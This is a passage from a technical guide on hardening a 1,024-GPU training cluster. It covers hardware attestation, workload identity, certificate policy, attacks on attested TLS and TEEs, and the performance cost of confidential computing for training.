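where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values. Software can add to this chain but cannot set the value directly, so a malicious startup program can't erase its own measurement. Measured boot doesn't stop that program from running, however. Secure boot, a separate feature, refuses to run startup software without an approved signature.

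The nonce prevents an attacker from recording a good report, altering the machine and sending the old report later. The public key prevents an attacker from using a healthy node's report to get a certificate for the attacker's own key.

*RFC 9334* describes two common ways to deliver the result. In the background-check model, the relying party sends each attester's evidence to the verifier. In the passport model, the attester obtains the result once and shows it to every relying party. The passport model suits a training cluster better because it requires fewer appraisals. The 64 nodes in the two middle pipeline stages each have 33 peers, and the 64 in the first and last stages each have 32. A background check of every peer would require 4,160 appraisals (64 × 33 + 64 × 32), compared with 128 if each node carries a certificate.

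### What each report covers

A server contains several processors with their own firmware, and no single report covers all of them.

| Source of the report | What it measures | What it does not measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip in the server | Server firmware and, if the operator sets it up, the boot loader and operating system kernel | Programs that start later, unless the operating system records them |
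| Processor TEE (Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP) | The startup software of a protected virtual machine | The host's operating system, and containers the virtual machine downloads later |
| NVIDIA GPU | GPU firmware and driver-related values | The training program and the numbers it calculates |
| ConnectX-7 network card | The card's firmware | RDMA keys and permissions |
| BlueField-3 network processor | Firmware of the network card, the Arm processor and the security controller | The traffic rules that the card is enforcing |

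A TPM can also establish which machine is connecting. SPIRL's *TPM Device Identity*, the documentation of a commercial identity product, compares two methods. The first uses a key from the TPM's manufacturer and needs no setup on each machine, but it identifies only the chip. The second uses a device identity certificate (DevID) that the operator or a supplier installs in advance. The server then challenges the machine to prove that it controls the certificate's private key and that the key is inside the expected TPM, so a copy of the key on another machine fails.

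According to NVIDIA's attestation documentation, the TPM register for the BIOS and other early startup code has a published reference value, but the registers for platform configuration and for UEFI drivers (another kind of startup code) do not. The operator has to record reference values for those registers from a machine it already trusts.

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP run a whole virtual machine in encrypted memory that the host cannot read. They treat the host's operating system as untrusted, so their attestation reports do not show whether it is compromised. With TDX, the virtual machine obtains a report from a module in the host, then passes it to a protected program called the quoting enclave, which signs it. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps and the matching ones for an NVIDIA GPU.

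At startup, the GPU generates an attestation key and signs its public half with an identity key built into the device. The verifier follows the certificate chain and checks NVIDIA's online service to see whether any certificate has been revoked. It then downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the installed driver and firmware and compares them with the GPU's report. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results a verifier can return, which include the GPU's identifier, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled. They can also include the GPU's connections to NVSwitches, the chips that link the GPUs in a server.

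It is unclear exactly what the driver measurements in the GPU check cover, and a developer raised this question on NVIDIA's forum in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* *GPU Claims* describes an architecture check that accepts only the Ampere and Hopper generations, but the example's GPUs are from the newer Blackwell generation. Intel (2026) lists a Blackwell GPU, the B200, as supported by its own service, which attests a protected virtual machine and its GPUs together. The operator should therefore test the chosen verifier on the actual hardware.

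Software that combines processor and GPU attestation results does not yet have a settled common format. Yeluri, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose one in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a draft that expires in November 2026.

### Evidence from network cards

Firmware on the network cards enforces RDMA keys, and BlueField cards may also filter a hijacked host's traffic. An admission check that covers only the processor and GPU would miss altered firmware on these cards.

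For the ConnectX-7, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists four firmware hashes with published reference values and a hash of the chip's security settings without one. A planned version adds the status of debug tokens, which can unlock special functions on the card. The expected value is all zeros, so a verifier could easily reject a card with an active token.

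The BlueField-3 reports three firmware hashes with reference values. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* also lists six hashes without reference values, which cover the card's security configuration and the counters that prevent a return to old firmware. These six values are specific to each card, so the operator should record them at installation and investigate any later change that maintenance does not explain.

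The verifier can request a BlueField's report through the card's management controller. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes one set of measurements for the card's network and Arm components and another for the management controller, so a full check needs two requests. Each request should include a fresh 32-byte nonce.

These requests travel over the out-of-band management network, which training nodes should not be able to use. A collector on an administrator's machine can send the requests and forward the signed answers to the verifier. The verifier does not need to trust the collector to leave the answers unaltered, because any change would invalidate the signature.

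### Connecting a machine to a job and role

Attestation cannot show what a node is supposed to do, because a training node and a rollout node may have identical hardware and boot software. The operator needs a separate record that assigns machines and programs to roles.

SPIFFE is an open standard for naming workloads, and SPIRE implements it. A SPIRE server first identifies each node, using plugins that its administrators choose. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists built-in methods that include join tokens, cloud identity documents, existing certificates and a TPM with a DevID. An agent on the node then identifies each local process by properties such as its user account or container image. The agent compares these properties with registration entries fetched from the server and gives the process a server-signed certificate for the matching identity.

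The DevID method identifies the calling machine, but the operator has to add a check of what the machine has loaded. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* notes that developers can build additional plugins, so a custom plugin could require the machine to have recently passed the verifier's check.

The agent runs on the node, so an attacker who controls the host can request any identity registered for that node. Registration entries should therefore be narrow. If every node may request the identities of both training workers and rollout workers, an attacker who hijacks a rollout node can request a training worker's identity.

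In the example cluster, a worker's certificate should contain the run, role, rank, node and an assignment number. The coordinator increases the assignment number whenever it gives a rank to a different node. Otherwise, an evicted node and its replacement could both hold valid certificates for the same rank.

The worker's role determines which control methods it may call, and its rank determines which memory it may reach, because the rank fixes its position in the model. Suppose nodes 0 to 3 form the first replica, nodes 4 to 7 the second, and so on. Node 77 then holds the second pipeline stage of its replica and runs ranks 616 to 623. It exchanges activations with nodes 76 and 78 and gradients with the 31 other nodes that hold the same stage.

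Network cards do not check certificates when they serve RDMA requests, so the software has to check them before it hands out the keys:

1. Each worker on node 77 creates a separate staging buffer for each peer.
2. It places the buffer's remote key in the rendezvous store, labeled with the peer's rank.
3. A peer connects to the store with its certificate.
4. The store checks the run, role, rank and assignment number, and returns only the keys labeled with that rank.

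A worker on node 73, which holds the same stage as node 77 in another replica, can obtain a key for node 77's gradient buffer, but a worker on node 74 cannot obtain any key for node 77, even with a valid certificate.

PyTorch's TCPStore cannot enforce this rule because it does not authorize callers, and NCCL exchanges RDMA keys over its own connections. The operator would have to modify both or rely on coarser rules in the switches. When a peer's certificate expires, the software must also invalidate that peer's keys, since an open RDMA connection will otherwise keep working.

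### C8s as a worked architecture

Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) describe in *C8s* how to combine these parts on Kubernetes, a widely used system that schedules containers across a cluster. The three work at Confidential.ai, which develops C8s. Their paper contains no performance measurements and is useful mainly as a detailed design.

C8s assumes that an attacker may control Kubernetes itself. The scheduler can still choose where a container should run, but it cannot grant the container an identity or access to secrets. A separate Certificate Distribution Service (CDS) does that. The CDS acts as both verifier and issuer, and checks five things before it signs a certificate:

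- The key that signed the report has a certificate chain from the hardware manufacturer.
- The report's signature is valid.
- The measurement is on the operator's list of approved values.
- The platform's security version meets the minimum.
- The nonce is the one the CDS sent.

The protected virtual machine can contain either a whole node or a single pod, which is a group of containers that Kubernetes schedules together. Pod-level protection is the default and isolates customers from each other better. But a GPU in confidential mode can belong to only one virtual machine at a time, so pods in separate virtual machines cannot share it. Asad and colleagues consider node-level protection attractive when a single organization runs the training.

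In the example cluster, one virtual machine per node would hold all eight workers and their GPUs. The workers would share an operating system kernel, so an attacker who exploited it from one worker could reach the other seven. This is another reason to run model-written code on a separate node.

A boot measurement does not cover container images that the node downloads after booting. C8s covers them with a program that intercepts every container launch on the node and checks the image's hash against a signed list. If the hash is not on the list, the container does not start. A compromised scheduler therefore cannot add a container that reads the training job's memory. The check cannot detect an attack on an approved image while it is running, so a training program that accepts arbitrary RPCs stays just as vulnerable.

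To form an attested connection, a pod generates a key pair in encrypted memory and includes the public key's hash in its attestation evidence. The CDS issues a certificate only if this hash matches the key in the pod's certificate request. Two pods then connect with mutual TLS, each checking the CDS's signature on the other's certificate instead of examining an attestation report.

The main gap in C8s for distributed training is that it doesn't cover RDMA traffic. C8s redirects a pod's TCP traffic through its encrypted connections, but RDMA bypasses the operating system's TCP software. C8s would therefore protect heartbeats and other control messages, while gradients and activations would still depend on RDMA keys and switch rules.

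The CDS also needs a starting point for trust, so when the cluster is installed, the operator manually verifies its attestation report and signs the initial list of approved values. Anyone who later steals the CDS's signing key can issue certificates for any role, although the key does not decrypt past traffic. Control of the approved list is just as sensitive, so two people should have to sign each change.

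### NVIDIA's reference design

NVIDIA's reference architecture for confidential containers also uses Kubernetes and protected virtual machines, but its main purpose is to release secrets. NVIDIA's *Attestation* explains that software in the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and GPU and sends it to Trustee, an open-source verifier and key service. If the evidence passes, Trustee releases a secret, such as the key that decrypts a model. Only the virtual machine has a GPU driver, according to NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*.

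An operator could use this mechanism to release the storage credential for an approved checkpoint only to nodes that pass attestation. A node that failed could not load the model, even if it joined the network.

Unlike C8s, the reference architecture in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* does not provide attested connections between workers. It keeps network traffic outside the protected area and leaves applications to set up their own secure channels. It also does not support direct transfers between devices over the server's internal bus, so GPUs could not send gradients straight to their network cards. The current design is therefore better suited to running a model on one server than to training one across 128 servers.

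A virtual machine that uses several GPUs must have all the GPUs on the host. This fits the example cluster, where each node belongs to one job.

Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can normally open a command line inside a protected virtual machine and read its data. NVIDIA's design blocks such commands with a policy inside the virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues instead attest the application separately, release secrets only to that application, and disable memory dumps.

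NVIDIA warns that the host can alter environment variables unless Trustee supplies them as sealed secrets. PyTorch jobs often receive their rank and the coordinator's address through environment variables. A worker should therefore check its assigned rank against its certificate and verify the coordinator's certificate before accepting commands.

### Admitting a replacement for node 77

Suppose the operator has evicted node 77 and wants to replace it with a spare. When the spare arrived, staff recorded its TPM certificate, the identifiers of its GPUs and network cards, and the measurements that have no published reference values. The spare now boots on a quarantine network where it can reach only the verifier and the issuer.

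| Message | What the receiver checks | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Spare sends its TPM certificate to the verifier | The TPM holds the key, and the machine is in the inventory and not on the eviction list | The verifier refuses and alerts the operator |
| Verifier sends a nonce to the spare and the management collector | The verifier's certificate | The spare sends no evidence |
| Spare sends TPM, processor and GPU reports with the hash of its new public key | Signatures, nonce, measurements, minimum versions and debug status | The spare stays in quarantine |
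| Collector sends the network cards' reports | Signatures, nonce, firmware and the recorded values for each card | The spare stays in quarantine |
| Verifier reports the pass to the coordinator, which assigns ranks 616 to 623 and informs the issuer | The pass is recent, and the old assignment has ended | The issuer signs nothing |
| Issuer sends eight worker certificates | The keys, run, role and ranks match the request | The spare discards them |
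| Spare registers with the coordinator | The certificates and the current assignment number | The coordinator closes the connection |
| Coordinator sends the start command | The coordinator's certificate, the rank and the number of an approved configuration | The workers do not start |

After the switches open the routes that node 77 needs, the workers get their peers' RDMA keys from the store, load the signed checkpoint, and resume the run.

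The response to a failed attestation should depend on the cause. If a report arrives with an old nonce, the verifier can send a new nonce and retry once. An unknown firmware hash requires an investigation, because it could come from an attack or from an update that nobody added to the approved list. The software should not fall back to a join token in either case, because an attacker could then avoid attestation by making it fail.

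Attestation should take little time. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds for one TDX virtual machine with one H200 GPU. Their verifier ran on the same server, and they skipped some checks that did not yet support their hardware, so a complete check of an eight-GPU node would take longer.

Booting the server and investigating a failure are likely to take much longer than that, and the other GPUs sit idle meanwhile. The operator should therefore attest spares regularly before they are needed, and again with a new nonce at admission.

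### How long a certificate should last

Short-lived certificates limit how long an attacker can use a stolen key. SPIRE's certificates last one hour by default, and administrators can change this for each identity, according to CNCF TAG Security's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*. C8s certificates last hours instead of days. C8s has no separate way to revoke them, so a node that fails its next attestation keeps its access until its current certificate expires.

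With a one-hour certificate and no revocation, an attacker may have up to an hour of access after the operator detects the compromise. A shorter lifetime reduces this period but makes the cluster more dependent on the issuer. The table is for a cluster in which each of the 1,024 workers renews its certificate halfway through the certificate's lifetime.

| Certificate lifetime | Longest access after detection | Renewals per minute | Issuer outage that every worker can survive |
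|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 410 | 2.5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 34 | 30 minutes |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 1.4 | 12 hours |

If certificates last only five minutes, a brief issuer failure could stop the entire run. Certificates that last a day give an intruder far too much time. One hour is a reasonable compromise if the operator can also cut off a node immediately. The switches can block the node, and the coordinator can send the new assignment number to the other workers so that they reject the old certificates and invalidate the old RDMA keys.

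The operator should run more than one issuer. C8s uses two copies of the CDS that share a signing key, and either can serve requests alone. If both fail, existing certificates remain valid until they expire, but no new pod can join. The signing key exists only in the copies' encrypted memory, so after losing both, the operator must also verify a new CDS by hand, and every pod must get a new certificate.

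Attesting a worker each time it renews its certificate does not detect every compromise. If an attacker takes over a worker through a flaw in an approved program, the boot measurements stay the same and the worker passes its next attestation. The attacker can then keep renewing the certificate until another check detects the compromise.

### Firmware updates across the fleet

Every firmware update changes the measurements, so the operator has to update the reference values too. NVIDIA certifies the hardware and publishes these values for its network devices. A match therefore shows that a card is running firmware NVIDIA released, but that firmware may still have vulnerabilities. Operators can download the values from an NVIDIA service, and those for ConnectX cards also come with each firmware release. According to NVIDIA, the file format follows a draft standard and may change, so an update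 could also require changes to the verifier.

A repair can also change measurements. Some Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and continue to work normally. According to an NVIDIA advisory, this changes the GPU's measurements, and drivers older than version 550.127.05 do not recognize the change as legitimate. A healthy GPU can then fail attestation. An operator who treats every mismatch as an attack might roll back needlessly and lose hours of training.

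To update the example cluster without locking out healthy nodes, the operator can follow this order:

1. Verify the signatures on the new firmware and reference values.
2. Add the new values to the approved list while keeping the old ones.
3. Update one spare, attest it and test it in a short training job.
4. Update the other nodes in small groups during planned pauses.
5. Remove the old values once every node has passed with the new ones.

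If the old firmware's attestation values are removed before every node has updated, one-hour certificates mean that any node still on the old firmware would fail its next renewal and drop out within an hour. Keeping the old values indefinitely is unsafe, because an attacker could reinstall an earlier version with a known flaw and still pass attestation.

An urgent security fix may leave no time for a gradual update. If attackers are already exploiting the old firmware, the operator should save a checkpoint, stop the run and update all 128 nodes before readmitting them. A two-hour stop would lose 2,048 GPU-hours, which is less than the loss from a compromise that goes unnoticed for two hours. The operator should still treat the checkpoint as suspect until investigators have ruled out an earlier intrusion.

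## What attestation cannot show, and what it costs

A node can pass every admission check and still damage the run. Attestation shows only that particular hardware loaded particular software. Running the whole training job in a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects more, but it slows training and does not yet work well across many servers.

### What a genuine report leaves out

A measurement describes software only at the moment it loads, so it cannot show a later takeover or a flaw in an approved program. It can also miss part of what the machine loaded.

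The security company Trail of Bits found several gaps of this kind in a WhatsApp service that runs AI models on private messages inside TEEs. According to a summary of the audit, it found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. The protected virtual machine read its configuration after the measurement, so an attacker could use the configuration to load extra code without changing the report. The measurement also left out the tables that list the machine's devices for the operating system, so a malicious host could add a fake device and use it to read protected memory.

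Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) notes that the attestation reports originally contained no nonce or timestamp, so an attacker who broke into a TEE once could save its report and TLS keys and reuse them indefinitely.

Training software can have the same weaknesses, especially if it reads settings from environment variables or shared files. The operator should therefore measure the configuration as well as the program, or have each worker check its configuration against a signed hash.

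Attestation also does not show that a worker's numbers are correct. Approved software will calculate a harmful gradient from poisoned training text, and a GPU with a silent fault produces the same measurements as a healthy one. A TEE makes it harder for the host to alter the gradients, but the cluster still needs robust aggregation and recomputation.

All of these checks depend on the manufacturer's keys and on correct reference values. Anyone who stole a manufacturer's signing key could certify a fake chip, and anyone who added a malicious image to the approved list could run it on every node. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, is among those questioning whether confidential computing (the industry's name for computing in TEEs) can provide true digital sovereignty, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. An operator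 who already relies on a manufacturer's chips for every calculation takes on little extra risk by trusting its signatures too, though a government that buys foreign hardware may reasonably disagree.

### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

A genuine report can also come from a different machine than the one at the other end of the connection. This risk arises in attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encrypted connections most internet services use.

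In a diversion attack, the client reaches the wrong server. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyzes protocols that send an attestation report in place of the server's usual certificate. The client learns what software the server runs, but not whose server it is. An attacker who has compromised one TEE anywhere can redirect the connection to that machine and read whatever the client sends.

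In a relay attack, the report comes from the right server but the connection does not end there. The attacker must first steal the private key that the server uses for its TLS connections. The attack then works as follows:

1. The client tries to connect to the server, and the attacker intercepts the connection.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the server and passes on the client's nonce.
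3. The server returns a fresh report that contains the nonce and a hash of its public key.
4. The attacker forwards the report and uses the stolen key to sign the client's handshake, the opening exchange of a TLS connection.
5. The client accepts the report and agrees on encryption keys with the attacker.

A nonce does not prevent this attack because the report really is fresh. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection during the handshake, and all seven failed. The methods used two kinds of nonce, the server's public key, a value derived early in the handshake, and combinations of these. The researchers tested them with ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks.

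The systems they named include Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Meta's AI service and a project of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. The flaw in Cocos AI is listed as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity score of 7.5. NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected and says that no patch existed when the entry appeared in March. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists affected versions up to, but not including, 0.9.0, but Cocos AI published two more advisories about its attested TLS in August, both rated critical.

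| Organization | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the flaw in February and published an advisory in March |
| Confidential Computing Consortium | Declared its implementation vulnerable in July and archived it five days later |
| Authors of an IETF proposal for attested TLS | Withdrew the proposal in July |
| Edgeless Systems | Published an advisory in July; Sardar and colleagues consider Contrast still vulnerable |
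| Privasys | Published advisories in September and moved attestation to after the handshake |
| Meta | Sardar and colleagues list no response and consider its service still vulnerable |

The IETF also has a working group on attested connections, called SEAT. Sardar (2026) describes it as the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter.

### How serious the relay flaw is

Sardar and colleagues compare the severity score of 7.5 for this flaw with lower scores for other attacks on TEEs, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. But a relay attacker must already have extracted a key from a TEE, perhaps through one of those other attacks. Also, not all the scores in their draft's list of advisories are for this flaw. The highest is for a policy in Contrast that failed to detect some substituted software images.

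*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, by the confidential-computing vendor Anjuna, makes a similar objection to press coverage. It argues that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna has an interest in this view, but the proposed fix supports it, because moving attestation to after the handshake keeps the same hardware.

Researchers disagree mainly about how easily an attacker could steal the key. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for proving which organization owns a machine, treats a design as robust if the report covers the server's certificate, because under its assumptions the key could leak only through physical access. NIST's description of the CVE also lists side channels and transient execution attacks, which exploit how processors run instructions ahead of time. An attacker may be able to use these remotely.

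The remedy is to include in the report a value derived from the connection's shared secret. Both ends can compute this value after the handshake, using a TLS feature called an exporter. A relay attacker has two connections with different secrets, so a report made for one does not match the other. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message to the IETF's TLS mailing list, attributes the problem to the lack of a link between report and connection.

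*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, which adds this check without changes to the application, its TLS library or its certificates. The researchers tested it on hardware from the Chinese company Hygon, so operators with Intel or AMD processors would need to run their own tests.

In the example cluster, a diversion to an outside machine fails because that machine has no worker certificate. But an attacker who steals a worker's key can impersonate the worker until the certificate expires or the coordinator changes the assignment number. The operator should also use the exporter check when a node connects to the verifier or receives a secret.

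### Physical attacks on TEEs

In late 2025, researchers published three attacks called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each requires the attacker to open a server and place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its socket. The attacker can then observe or manipulate data travelling between the processor and memory.

Secure enclaves encrypt their memory, but *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, all exploit deterministic encryption. Encrypting the same data with the same key always produces the same text, so an attacker can recognize repeated values or put old ones back. Battering RAM gave researchers access to protected memory, while WireTap and TEE.fail extracted attestation keys. TEE.fail affects Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP and also defeats the protection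 of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

An attacker who has an attestation key can sign a valid report for software that never ran in a TEE. The IETF draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) says that WireTap and TEE.fail put diversion attacks into practice.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent attacks of this kind. WireTap and TEE.fail received no CVEs because the manufacturers' rules put such attacks out of scope, not because the attacks are harmless. Vendors of confidential computing sometimes promise more protection than this. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that people with physical access cannot read protected data. The 2025 attacks show that this claim is too broad.

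On a guarded site with a single owner, an attacker would have to enter the building, shut down a server, open it and restart it without anyone noticing. Locks, cameras and a rule requiring two people to be present for maintenance make this much harder. The operator should also investigate every unexplained shutdown and inspect new servers on arrival, since someone could have tampered with them during delivery.

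Guards do not protect against keys stolen elsewhere. An attacker could buy a server of the same type, extract its attestation key at home and use it to sign reports. A verifier that accepts reports from any genuine chip would accept these too, so the verifier in the example cluster should accept reports only from the processors and GPUs in its inventory.

Updating firmware can also help after a signing key is stolen. AMD processors derive the key that signs their attestation reports partly from the firmware version, so an update gives the processor a new key. The verifier must then reject reports from the old version.

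A customer who rents servers has no inventory of this kind. *TEE Anchor* would let the customer check that a machine belongs to the expected organization. Where a rented GPU offers no attestation, Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, suggest measuring its memory timing and network delays. They estimated one GPU's location to be within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center. But the timing test compared different GPU models, so it did not show that the method can distinguish two GPUs of the same model. The method also does not check firmware or protect data.

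### Gaps in NVIDIA's documentation

Outside researchers struggle to check how NVIDIA protects data in its GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study by IBM Research and Ohio State University, names three obstacles: NVIDIA's public descriptions leave out many technical details, most of the relevant software and firmware is closed-source, and the system is complex because NVIDIA added new protections to older ways of moving data.

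An outsider can confirm little about GPU attestation from the published documents. For instance, an NVIDIA talk described one processor on the GPU as responsible for attestation, but the company's patents describe another. Gu and colleagues do not consider this a security problem, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip.

The team reconstructed the design by modifying NVIDIA's open-source drivers and intercepting calls from its closed software. They tested whether data stayed protected on each path between the processor and the GPU, and reported their security findings to NVIDIA. Their server had eight H100 GPUs, but its confidential mode could not use several at once, so they tested only one. The study therefore provides little evidence about the links between GPUs that training depends on.

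Gu and colleagues also note that the GPU's protection fails if an attacker takes over the virtual machine that controls it. Confidential computing does not guarantee availability, because a hijacked host can still switch off its virtual machine, and the other workers then have to wait for it.

### What encryption costs in training

Data-parallel training can become very slow when GPUs encrypt everything they exchange. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models of various sizes in NVIDIA GPU trusted execution environments (TEEs). With four GPUs, training took 8.68 times as long on average. GPT-2-XL, which has only about 1.5 billion parameters, took 41.6 times as long.

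The slowdown came mainly from the all-reduce. In a ring of N GPUs, each GPU sends data in 2(N − 1) steps, so four GPUs need six steps and 32 need 62. At every step, the sender encrypts its data and adds a tag that reveals tampering, and the receiver checks the tag and decrypts the data. Training software also splits the gradients into many small transfers so that it can send some while it calculates others. This overlap usually saves time, but securing each transfer took so long that it had little benefit.

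Larger transfers reduced the slowdown. After the team tuned the amount of data PyTorch collects before each all-reduce, training still took 1.62 times as long as normal on two GPUs and 3.03 times as long on four. A three-month run would take about nine months at the four-GPU rate.

Asad and Grunseid measured a much lower cost on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Most of their benchmark concerns inference, meaning the use of a trained model, but it also includes three training tests:

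| Training test on eight GPUs | Time per step without a TEE | Time per step with a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, with some 8-bit calculations | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

(A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token.) The first test is the closest to the example cluster because both use tensor parallelism across the eight GPUs of one server. A 13% increase would add about 12 days to a three-month run, which is equivalent to losing 118 of the cluster's 1,024 GPUs. By comparison, four spare nodes that recompute 1/32 of the work add about 3% to the hardware.

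The two studies tested different kinds of parallelism, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Lee and colleagues tested data parallelism, while Asad and Grunseid tested tensor parallelism and a method that places different experts on different GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from a low overhead figure. They report a 10% loss of all-reduce speed, but the speeds they list are 185 and 156 gigabytes per second, a drop of about 16%. Their step times are more useful for planning because they include everything the GPUs did.

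For inference, the overhead was about 1% to 3% with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with some standard settings. The higher figures came largely from the software stopping after every step to wait for data from the GPU. A team that uses TEEs for rollout workers should therefore test its own software before relying on the lower figure.

Loading a model into a confidential GPU is also slow. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested one H100 that repeatedly switched between models and found that throughput was 45% to 70% higher without a TEE. Rollout workers load new parameters less often. If a rollout node split one copy of the example's model across its eight GPUs, each GPU would load 17.5 GB per update. This would take about 1.75 seconds at the 10 GB per second that Asad and Grunseid measured, a short delay if updates are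 several minutes apart.

TEEs also make GPUs harder to monitor. NVIDIA's confidential mode disables detailed profiling and some timing functions because they could reveal protected data. Engineers looking for a slow or faulty GPU therefore need to rely more on how long each step takes and on tests outside the TEE.

### Encrypted links and training across servers

Blackwell GPUs can now encrypt the links between GPUs in the same server. Confidential training across servers is much less advanced. Asad and Grunseid did not measure cross-server training, but they report that turning on confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA. Gradients must instead pass from the GPU to its server's CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to the other GPU.

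In the example cluster, the 8.5 GB of gradient data that each GPU receives per step would take at least 0.85 seconds over the encrypted path between the processor and the GPU, compared with 0.17 seconds over the network link. The estimate excludes any slowdown from sending and receiving at the same time, as well as the work of encrypting data for the network. Some of the delay could overlap with computation, but the 13% measured on one server is probably too low for the whole cluster.

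A standard called TDISP is meant to solve this problem by letting a protected virtual machine use devices such as GPUs and network cards directly and securely. The GPU, network card, processor and drivers must all support it. Asad and Grunseid say this support was not yet available for the system they tested. A full TEE is a poor choice for a large run that depends on RDMA until the operator can demonstrate TDISP on the intended hardware.

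### When a TEE is worth the cost

The choice depends mainly on whether the operator trusts the people and software that control the servers. If one organization owns the cluster, guards the site and controls its administrators, measured boot and workload identity are enough for most training nodes when combined with secure boot, an inventory of approved chips and the checks on gradients and parameters. The training job is still exposed to an attacker who takes over a host after it starts, so the operator also needs fast detection and clean checkpoints.

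A three-month run on 1,024 GPUs uses about 2.2 million GPU-hours, and a 13% slowdown from a TEE adds about 290,000. Recovering from a compromise that goes unnoticed for 60 days could take 1.48 million. By this rough calculation, which counts only GPU-hours, the TEE would have to prevent a loss of that size in about one run out of five to justify the slowdown. The case for a TEE is stronger if a host-level attacker could steal valuable parameters or private training data, because a rollback cannot undo a theft.

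Full TEEs make more sense when someone else controls the hosts. A company that fine-tunes a model with private data on one rented eight-GPU server may reasonably accept a 10% to 13% slowdown. So may organizations that train a model together but do not trust one another with their data, if the job fits on one server. Rented rollout nodes are also good candidates for them, because they mainly run inference and do not exchange gradients.

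An owner who worries about a few powerful administrators can protect the most sensitive services first. The certificate issuer, the verifier and the service that signs checkpoints do not need GPUs, so they can run in processor TEEs without slowing the exchange of gradients.

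## Combining the measures and testing the result

Each measure covers only part of the problem, and several work only if another is in place. A designer therefore has to choose them as a set and then attack the finished cluster to test whether they contain a compromised worker.

### What each measure does against each threat

In this table, "stops" means that the measure blocks the harm it targets, unless its own software has an exploitable flaw.

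| Measure | Faulty worker | Compromised process | Compromised host | Compromised platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method permissions and network rules | No effect | Stops function calls to other workers | Limits: the attacker holds every credential on the node | Limits: the attacker may also disable filters on the node's network card |
| Message caps and quotas | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
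| Staging buffers and separate RDMA keys | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits: forged packets are easier to send |
| Robust aggregation | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Second shard owners | Stops false updates | Stops false updates | Stops them if the second owner is honest | Stops them if the second owner is honest |
| Random recomputation | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Signed checkpoints in write-once storage | Limits lost work | Limits lost work | Limits lost work | Limits lost work |
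| Workload identity | No effect | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Measured boot and attestation | No effect | No effect | Limits: catches altered startup software but not a later takeover | Limits: catches altered firmware in components that report it |
| Training in a TEE | No effect | No effect | Limits: protects memory but cannot prevent a shutdown | Limits: physical attacks can defeat it |

Identity, attestation and TEEs do not protect against a faulty chip, so a team that mainly fears hardware faults should spend its money on the other measures.

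### How the measures depend on one another

Method permissions and per-caller message quotas both rely on caller identity, which requires each private key to stay on one machine. If the start-up script saves every worker's key in a directory that all 128 nodes mount, an attacker who controls one node can copy the keys and use valid certificates to pose as any worker in the cluster. Each node should generate its own keys instead. The attacker can still copy the keys of the eight workers on the hijacked node, so the switches should also block that node's workers from connecting through any other port.

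Robust aggregation depends on identity too, because every rule assumes a maximum number of bad replicas. If one attacker can register as 16 of the 32 replicas, no rule can give a general guarantee.

If each shard has a second owner, senders need to commit to their gradients. Otherwise, a hijacked node could send one version of its gradient to the shard's owner and another to the second owner. The two honest machines would then calculate different parameters, and the operator might evict one of them. If every sender first publishes a hash of each slice of its gradient, as in Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, the two owners can compare what they received and identify the node that sent conflicting versions.

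Nothing in the chain from hardware key to method permission judges a gradient.

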